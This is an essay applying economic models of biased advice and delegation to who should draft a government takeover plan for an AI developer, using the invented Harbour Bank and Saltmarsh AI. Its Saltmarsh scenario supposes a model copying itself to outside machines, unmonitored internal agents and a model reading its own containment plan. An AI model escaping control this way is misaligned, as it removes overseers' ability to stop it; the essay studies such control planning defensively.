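Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem since the 1970s. Somebody has to make a decision, and the person who knows most about it wants a different outcome than the decision-maker does. The decision-maker can let that person decide, or ask for their advice and then decide.

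### Handing over the decision or asking first

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the standard example. Applied to a resolution plan, the example treats the best plan as a number between 0 and 1. Every number is equally likely, and only the firm knows which is best. The firm wants a number higher by b, which measures its bias. The authority's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen plan and the best one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

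Resolution plans for Harbour Bank, an invented example, fall on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 makes the bank move its whole payments system out of its parent company and 1 leaves everything where it is. Harbour wants to spend less on the move, so it prefers a plan with a higher number than the right one.

If Harbour decides, it uses everything it knows but chooses a plan that is too high by its full bias, b, so the authority loses b².

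If the authority asks Harbour and then decides, it can't simply believe the answer. Harbour would add b to the truth, the authority would learn to subtract it, and Harbour would then add more. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the two sides settle on the firm reporting only a range that contains the right number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the result.

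The number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The authority's average loss is then:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the authority would lose if all the ranges were equally wide. The second is the extra loss from each range being 4b wider than the one below it.

Suppose Harbour's bias is 0.1 and it reports one of two ranges, divided at 0.3. The authority chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the upper. A bank whose right number is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no preference between the two reports. A bank whose right number is below 0.3 does better by reporting the lower range, and one whose right number is above 0.3 does better by reporting the upper range, so both reports are truthful.

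The lower range covers 30% of the possibilities and the upper range 70%, so the authority learns more when Harbour admits that it needs a lot of work than when it says it needs little.

The authority loses 0.031 on average by asking, but only 0.010 by letting Harbour decide. The comparison changes as the bias grows:

| Bias (b) | Ranges (N) | Loss if the firm decides | Loss if the authority asks, then decides | Loss if the firm decides within limits |
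|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once b reaches 0.25, there is only one range and Harbour can't say anything useful. The authority's best choice is then 0.5, with an average loss of one twelfth, or 0.083. Letting Harbour decide loses b², which is smaller until b reaches about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the authority can learn nothing from what Harbour says but would still do better to let Harbour choose. Ottaviani reports that Wouter Dessein, in a 2002 paper, extended the case for handing over the decision to a much wider set of situations, provided the bias is small enough.

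The last column gives the authority's loss if it lets Harbour decide but rules out the plans that suit Harbour best. The best limit is to forbid any number above 1 − b, which reduces the loss to b² − 4b³/3. With a bias of 0.3, Harbour could choose anything up to 0.7, and the authority would lose 0.054, less than if it let Harbour choose freely or ignored it. With this kind of limit, letting the firm decide is worthwhile until b reaches 0.5. US regulators set a similar limit when they forbid banks to assume a government rescue in their living wills.

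All of these averages depend on every number being equally likely. Bank regulators have seen enough failures to make a rough guess at the odds, but nobody has seen a government take over an AI developer. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. If the rule can't involve chance, the authority should let the firm decide for b up to 0.5 and impose a fixed plan above that.

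They find that the authority can do better with a default plan. The firm may depart from the default only by a wide margin, and chance partly determines how much freedom it gets. For instance, with a bias of 0.5, the authority could impose a plan of 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise let the firm choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This would reduce the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. A regulator might struggle to defend a lottery in court, but it could still set a demanding default and refuse small concessions.

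### The cost of inspecting and the cost of using someone else's plan

The standard example leaves out two things that mattered in the bank cases: an authority can send inspectors, and officials may have to carry out a plan they didn't write.

Suppose an inspection reveals the right number but adds a loss of k. The authority then chooses the right plan and loses only k. If k is 0.02 and Harbour's bias is 0.1, the authority does better to let Harbour decide, because it then loses only 0.010. If the bias is 0.2, letting Harbour decide loses 0.040, so the inspection is better. The two options lose the same amount when the squared bias, b², equals k, which here means a bias of about 0.14. An inspection is never worthwhile if k is above 0.083, because the authority would lose less by choosing 0.5 without learning anything.

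Real inspections reveal less, and one that finds only some of the problems leaves the authority relying on Harbour for the rest.

Now suppose officials lose an additional amount, e, whenever they carry out a plan the firm wrote. They might misread an instruction or not know why the plan rejects an obvious shortcut. Letting Harbour decide then means a loss of b² + e, but the authority can avoid e by asking Harbour and drafting the plan itself. If Harbour's bias is 0.1, the authority should draft the plan when e is more than about 0.021.

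Whatever the bias, that threshold is never higher than one forty-eighth, or about 0.021, which is a quarter of what the authority would lose by choosing with no information. If officials lose more than that by working from the firm's plan, the authority should write the plan even if the firm is almost perfectly honest. An authority can learn a great deal by asking an honest firm, so it doesn't need to hand over the decision. If the authority can set the best limit on the firm's choice, the threshold can be higher, but it never exceeds about 0.042.

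The two costs combined can also change the answer. With a bias of 0.1 and an inspection cost of 0.02, the authority should let Harbour decide if e is zero. If e is 0.015, Harbour's plan costs 0.025 in total, more than the cost of inspection, so the authority should inspect the bank and write the plan itself.

The same argument favors having the firm write the plan if the firm will carry it out, because its managers would otherwise be working from somebody else's instructions. This fits how the EU divides the work for both banks and chemical sites, although Credit Suisse's managers showed that a firm might not carry out even a plan it wrote itself.

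These thresholds help show which facts would change the answer to who should write a plan. A regulator can't use them to settle the question, because nobody has measured b, k or e for a real bank.

The example also assumes that the firm knows the right number, but firms can be wrong about themselves, as Anthropic was about its biological weapons filters. Ottaviani considers an adviser whose information is correct with probability t and otherwise random, and who can't tell which it is. If the adviser decides, the loss is b² + (1 − t²)/12. With a firm that has a bias of 0.1 and is right 80% of the time, the authority's loss is 0.040, and three-quarters of that comes from the firm's ignorance. The bias at which the authority should stop letting the firm decide also falls, from 0.289 to about 0.231.

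### A living will is only a report

The best result for the firm, a loss of only b², depends on the authority accepting a plan that it knows is biased. But under US law a living will binds nobody, so the bank is only giving advice. The American system is therefore closer to the "ask, then decide" column, which at every bias below 0.289 is worse for the authority than accepting the firm's plan.

Any government would find it hard to promise to follow the firm's plan. The Single Resolution Board departed from its own plan for Banco Popular when a better option appeared, and was right to do so. A government would be even less likely to follow a plan written by an AI developer if following it looked dangerous. Letting the firm decide makes the most sense when its bias is small, but doing so requires a commitment that officials would probably break in an emergency.

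US agencies have more power than someone who only asks for advice, because they can reject a plan and eventually impose penalties. Economists disagree about how useful such a veto is. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, challenged earlier work that found it better to hand over the decision outright unless the two sides' interests were very far apart.

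Asking has another weakness. The losses in the table assume that the two sides communicate as well as their interests allow, but *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that communication can also collapse. If the authority ignores the firm's reports, the firm has no reason to investigate before writing them. The reports are then worthless, so the authority is right to ignore them, and neither side can fix this alone.

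This plausibly explains why the oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico were nearly identical. The regulator didn't check the plans, so better engineering would have been wasted on it. If it had checked more closely, it would have found little engineering to examine.

Some readers of a plan may take it more literally than others. Ottaviani shows that a biased adviser exaggerates more when some readers take the advice literally. The adviser overstates by b/(1 − p), where b is the adviser's bias and p is the share of readers who correct for the exaggeration. With a bias of 0.1 and half the readers taking the advice literally, the overstatement is 0.2. An experienced reader subtracts 0.2 and learns the truth, while a literal reader loses 0.04, four times as much as if the firm had made the decision itself.

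A living will can have some readers who are able to correct for the firm's bias and others who aren't. A reviewer who has read Harbour's plans for years may know which claims to discount, but the official who arrives on a Friday evening to carry out the plan probably doesn't. The authority can protect her by having the reviewer write down those corrections, which is already a step towards the authority drafting its own plan.

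### People tell the truth until it costs them

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that compared consulting a better-informed worker with letting the worker decide. A manager had to choose one of three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favourite was the manager's worst. The researchers set the chance of this conflict at 25%, 40% or 60%.

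Workers were more truthful than the simplest version of the theory predicts. When the chance of conflict was 60%, that version predicts that their messages carry no information, but the link between the real situation and the message scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 when conflict was least likely.

But the workers were truthful mainly when their interests matched the manager's. When their interests conflicted, they were open about it in only 2% to 12% of cases and usually lied outright. When conflict was most likely, managers earned less on average, either by asking the workers or by letting them decide, than they would have by always choosing the same project.

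Students playing for a few euros are very different from a bank's lawyers, and the workers couldn't be fined for lying. Still, the pattern is a warning for anyone reviewing a long plan. Harbour could accurately describe the hundreds of systems it has no reason to lie about, and mislead the authority only about the one that would cost $80 million to move. A reviewer who checked a random sample of pages would probably conclude that the plan was honest.

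The managers adjusted sensibly when they had to let the workers decide. They left all three projects open 66% of the time when conflict was least likely, but only 13% when it was most likely. A regulator could similarly let a firm describe its own routine operations, but set the assumptions itself wherever an honest answer would be against the firm's interest.

### Penalties help if they punish the false claim

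A firm's reports become much more useful if lying carries a penalty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, takes the standard example and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the exaggeration. The penalty could come from random audits, the work of falsifying records, or people's dislike of lying.

Firms still exaggerate in Kartik's model, but more predictably. When a firm needs a lot of work, the authority can infer how much, because each amount leads to a different claim. The firms that need the least work all make the most favourable claim possible, so the authority can't tell them apart.

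Suppose Harbour's bias is 0.1 and the penalty is a quarter of the square of its exaggeration. Kartik's formulas imply that the authority could identify the right number exactly if it was below about 0.62. The average loss from asking would fall from 0.031 to about 0.0045, less than half the loss from letting Harbour decide. Kartik's calculations show that asking is better than letting the firm decide at every level of bias if the penalty is at least this steep.

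The penalty has to depend on how far a bank's claims are from the truth. American sanctions for living wills depend mainly on whether the plan looks workable, which gives a bank more reason to hide weaknesses it hasn't fixed. A regulator that wants candour should punish a concealed weakness much more heavily than a reported one.

The authority also has to learn the truth while a penalty can still hurt somebody. It can do this for claims it can test on an ordinary day, such as how quickly a bank can fill a data room. Claims about how customers or a rogue AI model would behave in a crisis are harder to test in time.

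### The firm may not know until it has to write

In the standard example, the firm already has the relevant knowledge, but a bank like Harbour discovers some facts only by drafting a plan. If an authority takes over the drafting, the bank may therefore have less to tell it.

Even when the firm's knowledge outweighs its bias, it doesn't follow that the firm should make the decision. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who can choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns whatever helps them most, but one who has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount advice based on self-serving research. In some circumstances, this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both sides, and asking the expert for advice then works better than handing over the decision.

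Similarly, if Harbour's own plan were final, its staff would look for the easiest way to satisfy the rules. If they had to convince a sceptical authority that a buyer could run the payments system, they would have more reason to investigate what the buyer would need. This incentive depends on the authority reading the plan closely enough to judge their case.

Under what legal scholars call "management-based regulation," the government requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks instead of telling them exactly what to do. Living wills and the internal plans of chemical plants both work this way. The approach suits industries whose firms differ too much for a single rule and whose results are hard for a regulator to measure. Where results are easy to measure, the regulator can set a standard and let each firm decide how to meet it.

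Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour this approach for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic. AI developers seem to fit the description because their models have many uses and change quickly, and regulators have trouble measuring how dangerous the models are. But that difficulty also makes it harder to tell whether a developer has planned seriously or only produced a convincing document.

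Management-based regulation also mainly aims to change what the firm itself does. That is a good reason to make a developer study how somebody else could run its systems and report what it finds, but a much weaker reason to let it choose what officials would do after removing its managers. An authority could require the developer to write a complete takeover plan as an exercise, question the engineers who worked on it, and then write the plan the authority's staff would follow.

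## Who could write each part of a takeover plan for an AI developer

Several organisations and researchers have proposed parts of a takeover plan for an AI developer. They have focused mostly on who could stop a dangerous model, and less on who would plan for running the company afterwards.

### What people have proposed

The proposal closest to bank resolution is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from the US think tank New Consensus. It would create a federal receiver for large AI and cloud companies that became insolvent. A council of regulators would decide in advance which companies the law covered. If a covered company failed, the receiver could remove its managers, run it as a temporary bridge company and forbid it to delete its model weights. The company would eventually become a public research institute or utility, and its shareholders would get nothing.

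New Consensus would replace living wills with "Conversion Planning" but doesn't say who would do it. Companies would have to keep technical documentation, leave a copy of their code with a third party, and have procedures for keeping important services running. Companies would therefore supply many of the facts, and the receiver might write the strategy.

The receiver could act only when a company was failing financially, so the proposal doesn't cover a thriving developer with a dangerous model. The ban on deleting weights also suits a bankruptcy better than a theft. If thieves were copying the weights, deleting an exposed copy might be safest.

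Members of Congress have started instead from the danger posed by AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. One of its sponsors also promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

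The Commerce Secretary would get that authority almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could order a company to halt a model without having anyone inside who knew how the company would do it.

A halting order is also much less than a takeover, because the company's own managers carry it out. The evaluators may matter more for planning, because they would be the first officials to work regularly inside a developer and would learn where things are and whom to ask. Under the other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the testing, so this knowledge would build up outside government. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss who would plan how to run a company after its managers had gone.

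The developers' own proposals leave more to the developers. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes but could not block a release. OpenAI suggests that agencies look into "model-containment playbooks" but does not say who would write them.

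Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

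The only arrangement already under way is voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as including "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

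*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank rules to AI and treats plans for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model as the equivalent of living wills. It doesn't say who would write those plans, but it would have working groups independent of the developer in trouble keep the emergency playbooks. The groups would consist of government evaluators, outside experts and technical staff from the developers, who would stand aside when they had a conflict of interest.

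Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each write and file their own "if-then" plan, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would keep the plans and look for gaps between them, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios.

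In China, a national standards committee has issued emergency guidelines for generative AI that cover every phase from prevention to reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes using developers' safety frameworks for the prevention and monitoring phases. The paper compares its subject to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes, whereas a takeover plan is comparable to a fire escape.

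Mengesha's registry is the most useful of these for deciding who should write what, because no single organisation knows everything a takeover would require. But separate filings only become a plan once somebody resolves any conflicts between them. For example, a hospital's filing might assume that a model will stay on while the developer's filing assumes that it will be switched off.

### One developer, seven parts

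Saltmarsh AI, an invented developer, is profitable and employs 2,500 people. It keeps model weights in its own data centre and with two cloud companies. Forty hospitals use its main model to summarise patient records, and thousands of AI agents write code and run experiments inside the company. One evening, officials conclude that the main model has started copying itself to outside machines, but Saltmarsh's managers disagree.

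None of the proposals divides a takeover plan into the parts below. The table and the judgements after it about who should write each part are inferences, mostly from what happened at banks and oil companies.

| Part | Who knows the facts | Who gains by misstating them | Who must act | How to rehearse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger and order of command | Officials know the law, while Saltmarsh and outside evaluators know the model | Saltmarsh by playing the danger down, or officials who want control by playing it up | A minister, a judge and whoever leads the takeover | Give them all the same evidence and two hours to decide |
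| Model weights and access credentials | Saltmarsh's security engineers | Saltmarsh, by leaving out stray copies | Those engineers and the cloud companies | Count the copies without warning, then have outsiders look for more |
| Training runs | The engineers in charge of them | Saltmarsh, by exaggerating the cost of stopping | The same engineers, or whoever controls the power | Stop a small run without notice and restart it |
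| Services for hospitals and others | The hospitals, more than Saltmarsh | Both, by exaggerating the dependence | Saltmarsh's operations staff and the hospitals | Move one willing hospital to its fallback for an hour |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | The suppliers | Suppliers that invest in Saltmarsh or compete with it | The suppliers | Ask a cloud company at night to cut off a test account |
| Key staff | Team leaders | Senior managers, by listing themselves | The authority, which has to persuade staff to stay | Repeat the exercise with everyone on the list absent |
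| Models used inside the company | Possibly nobody | Saltmarsh, by claiming to monitor them all | Engineers working without AI help | Suspend the agents for an hour and record what stops |

### Who gives the order

The triggers in bank law are based on capital and debts, so a takeover of Saltmarsh would need a different one. Its model has copied itself but hasn't hurt anyone. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would have to predict mass injuries or a billion dollars of damage, using Saltmarsh's own logs and against the advice of managers who know the model better. A looser trigger, such as a "serious and immediate danger", would let officials act sooner, but it would also make a takeover easier for a government that wanted control for some other reason.

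The legislature and the authority have to write this part, because Saltmarsh can't decide when the state may act against it. Saltmarsh can still tell them what evidence exists and how fast it could produce that evidence.

The plan also has to specify who is in charge, because otherwise two government departments could easily spend the first night of a takeover arguing over which of them leads it. In the United States, the three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, but Stan reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House's AI task force.

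Further down, an engineer on night duty at Saltmarsh needs to know that an order is real, because a thief who wanted the weights could phone her and claim to be from the government. The plan should give her a way to check, and she should have practised using it before a real takeover.

### Weights and training runs

A developer keeps copies of a model beyond the ones its customers use. Researchers have copies for experiments, the training software saves unfinished versions, and cloud companies may hold backups. Saltmarsh could list its main copies accurately and still leave out the one that would be easiest to steal. The company would have a reason to hide stray copies because they would embarrass it, and a researcher might have reasons to hide one from the company.

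Saltmarsh's engineers should write the instructions for locking the weights, because officials could easily write a command that locked out the wrong people. The authority should decide what the instructions must achieve and who may order a deletion. It could also hold one of the two keys needed to move the weights. That would guard against both a rogue employee and a rogue official, but it would give thieves a second organisation to attack.

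Training runs are simpler because developers save progress at intervals, so they can usually stop a run and resume it later. If Saltmarsh saves every half hour and stops for six hours, it loses at most six and a half hours of computing time. That could still cost millions of dollars, which gives the company a reason to describe stopping as riskier than it is. The authority could make stopping the default and have Saltmarsh argue for any exceptions in advance.

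Restarting may be hard even with the saved files. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, John Allard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab and blogs as jhallard, describes training as full of guesswork. When a run disappoints, even the people who designed it may struggle to work out why.

### Hospitals and suppliers

Saltmarsh knows which hospitals pay it, but it may not know which wards depend on the model or which hospitals use the model through another company's software. The hospitals should therefore write their own fallback instructions, as Mengesha would ask infrastructure operators to do. The authority should be sceptical of both the hospitals' and Saltmarsh's claims about how much depends on the service, because the hospitals want to keep it and Saltmarsh benefits if a takeover looks dangerous to patients.

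New Consensus expects customers to notice no interruption. That might be possible if Saltmarsh had merely run out of money. But if the model serving the hospitals is the one copying itself, officials have to either cut it off or leave it running. An older model might be good enough to replace it, but the hospitals would need to have tried it first.

Cloud companies can help the authority check what Saltmarsh says. They know how many of their machines Saltmarsh is using and where, and they can disconnect those machines without its help. They also have interests of their own. New Consensus describes large technology companies that invest in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spend the money on the investors' computers. Some of these companies also build competing models. The authority should write this part with each cloud company separately and compare its answers with Saltmarsh's.

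It would also need a power like the one that temporarily stops a failing bank's trading partners from cancelling contracts. Otherwise, a cloud company worried about not being paid could switch off machines that officials needed. Chip suppliers would matter less in the first week, since chip orders take months or years to arrive.

### Staff and the models they work with

If the authority asked Saltmarsh's managers for a list of key people, they would probably name the most senior ones. On the first night, officials might have more use for the engineer who can open the access logs. Saltmarsh should supply the list, but the authority has to write the offer that persuades people to stay, because the managers it removes can't promise anything on its behalf. New Consensus would forbid mass layoffs and allow competitive pay. It would also wipe out the shareholders, who could include many of the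 engineers officials most needed.

The engineers do much of their work through AI agents. Mehta points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and that few rules cover this internal use. A developer may not know everything its agents can access, and Anthropic has admitted to leaving some of its own agents unmonitored.

If officials distrust one model, they may have to suspend every agent that runs on it, including those that maintain the servers and search the logs. Saltmarsh's engineers would then have to work without tools they use all day. Saltmarsh can list its agents, outside evaluators can check the list, and the authority can decide which agents to suspend first. But nobody is likely to know what would break until someone tries suspending them.

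### Two instructions, written three ways

The differences between authors are easiest to see in the wording. These are invented instructions for the weights and the hospitals.

| | Saltmarsh drafts | The authority drafts | They split the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | "Our security team will lock all production copies within one hour of a valid order." | "The authority will take custody of all copies of the weights and revoke all access." | "The duty security engineer runs Saltmarsh's locking procedure, which took 52 minutes in the last test. An official compares the result with that day's list of copies and with the cloud companies' own lists. Only the head of the takeover may order a deletion." |
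| Hospitals | "Any change to the service would endanger patients, so it must continue unaltered." | "Services to hospitals will continue without interruption." | "Saltmarsh moves the 31 hospitals that have tested the previous model onto it. The other nine use their written fallback. If the previous model is also suspect, all 40 do." |

Saltmarsh's instruction for the weights could be true and still leave out the researchers' copies, because it covers only "production copies", meaning those that serve customers. The authority's instruction covers every copy but doesn't name anybody who could lock one. The split version gives an official a step to take and a way to notice if it hasn't worked, although a copy missing from every list would still be missed.

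The hospital instructions written by Saltmarsh alone and those written by the authority alone both keep the model running, but for different reasons. Saltmarsh wants a takeover to look harmful. The authority wants to reassure people, so it promises to keep running the model even though the purpose of the takeover is to stop it. The split version says that nine hospitals would lose the service, which either party would have been reluctant to write alone.

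### Would the knowledge leave with the staff?

Allard gives the most detailed argument that seizing a developer would defeat its own purpose. In his scenario, the government starts by demanding access to a model and ends with seats on the board. The staff slow down, a few important researchers leave, and then investors and customers leave too. The government gains control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. Much of what made the company valuable was never written down, so nobody could hand it over. Money might not persuade the leading researchers to stay, because many of them are already rich and care more about the mission.

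This is a serious objection to running a developer for months, which is how long the FDIC expects a Title II takeover of a bank to last. It is a weaker objection to an emergency takeover, because officials who want to stop a theft need the security and operations staff for only a few days and can succeed even if Saltmarsh later falls behind its competitors.

The objection also has less bearing on who should write the plan than it seems to. If knowledge can't be written down, neither Saltmarsh nor the authority can put it in a plan. Practising alongside the people who have it would help officials.

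Allard raises a difficulty for his own argument. Developers are trying to automate research, and a company that depended on 15 executives and a largely automated laboratory would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers. But a takeover plan might then have to rely on AI systems instead of researchers. If fewer people understood how Saltmarsh worked, more of the working knowledge would be in the systems that officials had come to investigate.

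### Owners with more to lose

Saltmarsh's owners would still have nearly everything to lose, unlike the owners of a failing bank. Suppose the company is worth $400 billion, a takeover would destroy half of that, and one candid paragraph in the plan would raise the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. Writing that paragraph would cost the owners $2 billion on average, which is 2,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation of California's AI safety law.

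Penalties alone are unlikely to outweigh a loss that large, so the government would also have to make takeovers less costly for owners. It could take control of only the dangerous model, return the company within a fixed time, and compensate the owners if they hadn't hidden anything. New Consensus would value a company's goodwill at zero, which is reasonable for an insolvent company that taxpayers might otherwise rescue. Applying that rule to a healthy company would give its managers an even stronger reason to conceal problems.

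The size of the owners' stake is the best argument against letting Saltmarsh write the strategy. It matters less if Saltmarsh writes the list of data centres, because an inspector can check that list the same afternoon.

### Plans that go out of date, and officials who can't use them

The facts in a takeover plan would change even faster than Anthropic's safety framework, which is often revised. Saltmarsh might move a model to a new cloud provider and reorganise its security team in the same week. An authority that reviewed its plan once a year, as EU bank authorities do, would usually have an outdated plan.

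Different parts of a plan go out of date at different rates. The legal trigger and the order of command might last for years, while the list of who is on call lasts a week. Saltmarsh could produce the short-lived facts on demand, as the FDIC wants banks to do with its virtual data room, and the authority could time how long that takes. The authority would then have to update only the slower-changing parts itself, though it would still need prompt notice of large changes, such as a new data centre.

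Governments also lack people who could use such a plan. OpenAI proposes letting CAISI hire quickly at competitive pay and bring in AI specialists temporarily. The proposal would also let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, so the government would lose a chance to find problems before release if CAISI were understaffed. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would help, but people who can test a model can't necessarily run a computing cluster. Borrowing engineers from Saltmarsh's competitors would fill the gap faster, but it would raise the same worries about trade secrets that arose when other oil companies' experts helped BP.

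A shortage of staff is a reason to doubt that an authority could write a good plan this year, but it is a weak reason to let Saltmarsh write one. The same few officials would have to carry out Saltmarsh's plan, and they would understand it less well than one they had written themselves. Similarly, a better plan from BP would not have given its regulator more experts.

### A plan that somebody could misuse

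A government with a takeover plan could use it to punish a company it disliked. The US government's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to take this risk seriously. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Allard recounts that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

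The courts have disagreed about what followed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. A takeover could do its damage in a weekend, but these rulings came about half a year after the dispute began.

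The government made its threats without any known takeover plan, so refusing to write one wouldn't protect a company. A plan could even offer some protection if the law made officials follow it and the plan required a judge's approval within two days. Mehta suggests further safeguards for a powerful AI regulator, including penalties for using reported data for other purposes, a board with seats for developers and civil society, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them. Mehta still counts abuse by the state as a basic limitation of any centralised design.

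Whether Saltmarsh or the authority drafted the plan would make little difference to an abusive government that had a copy. Dividing the plan between separate holders would matter more. The authority could keep the legal and command sections, while a court or an independent body held Saltmarsh's technical instructions and released them only when the trigger was met. Officials would need to practise using those instructions under supervision so that they did not read them for the first time during a takeover.

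The same precaution would help against theft. A list of where the weights are and who can reach them would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The plan shouldn't contain passwords or keys, and nobody should store it on Saltmarsh's own systems, where a misbehaving model might read it.

### Four arrangements

| Who drafts | Closest example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
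| Saltmarsh | US living wills | Its engineers look for problems that outsiders wouldn't think of | Its owners could lose billions by being candid |
| The authority, from whatever it can learn | The FDIC's own strategies for bank takeovers | The authors know their powers and will have to act | It can miss a system nobody mentioned |
| The authority, from facts that Saltmarsh supplies and outsiders test | EU bank plans, with more testing | It uses the company's knowledge without letting the company choose the strategy | It needs skilled officials and frequent exercises |
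| An independent body | Mehta's working groups | It has less to gain from either answer | It would not have to carry the plan out |

An independent body would be more useful for choosing the scenarios and judging the exercises than for writing the plan, because those tasks wouldn't require it to know how to run Saltmarsh. It seems the most attractive of the possible authors, since it could compare several developers, notice when one reported suspiciously few copies of its weights, and resist a government that wanted too much power. But it would depend on Saltmarsh for access and on the authority for action. If the developers paid it, as Anthropic's draft bill would allow for evaluators, it might also become less demanding. An outside contractor wrote the five oil companies' spill plans and still wasn't careful.

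The evidence from banks favours having the authority draft the plan from tested facts. This is an inference, since nobody has tried any of the four arrangements on an AI developer. FINMA's plan for Credit Suisse came closest to this arrangement among the bank plans. The arrangement is also consistent with the simple model of a biased adviser if officials find it hard to work from somebody else's plan.

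The authority would write the trigger, the order of command, the defaults and the offers to staff. Saltmarsh would write the procedures for locking its weights and stopping its training runs, and the hospitals and cloud companies would write their own parts of the plan. This resembles how the EU divides planning for chemical plants, except that officials would have to work on Saltmarsh's premises with some of the same engineers. The officials would therefore need to rehearse the company's procedures as well as their own.

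A government that started today wouldn't have the staff for this. It could begin with a practice plan from Saltmarsh, have outsiders test the parts that matter in the first few hours, and use that work to train its officials. The risk is that everyone would be satisfied with the exercise and the government would never build up its own staff.
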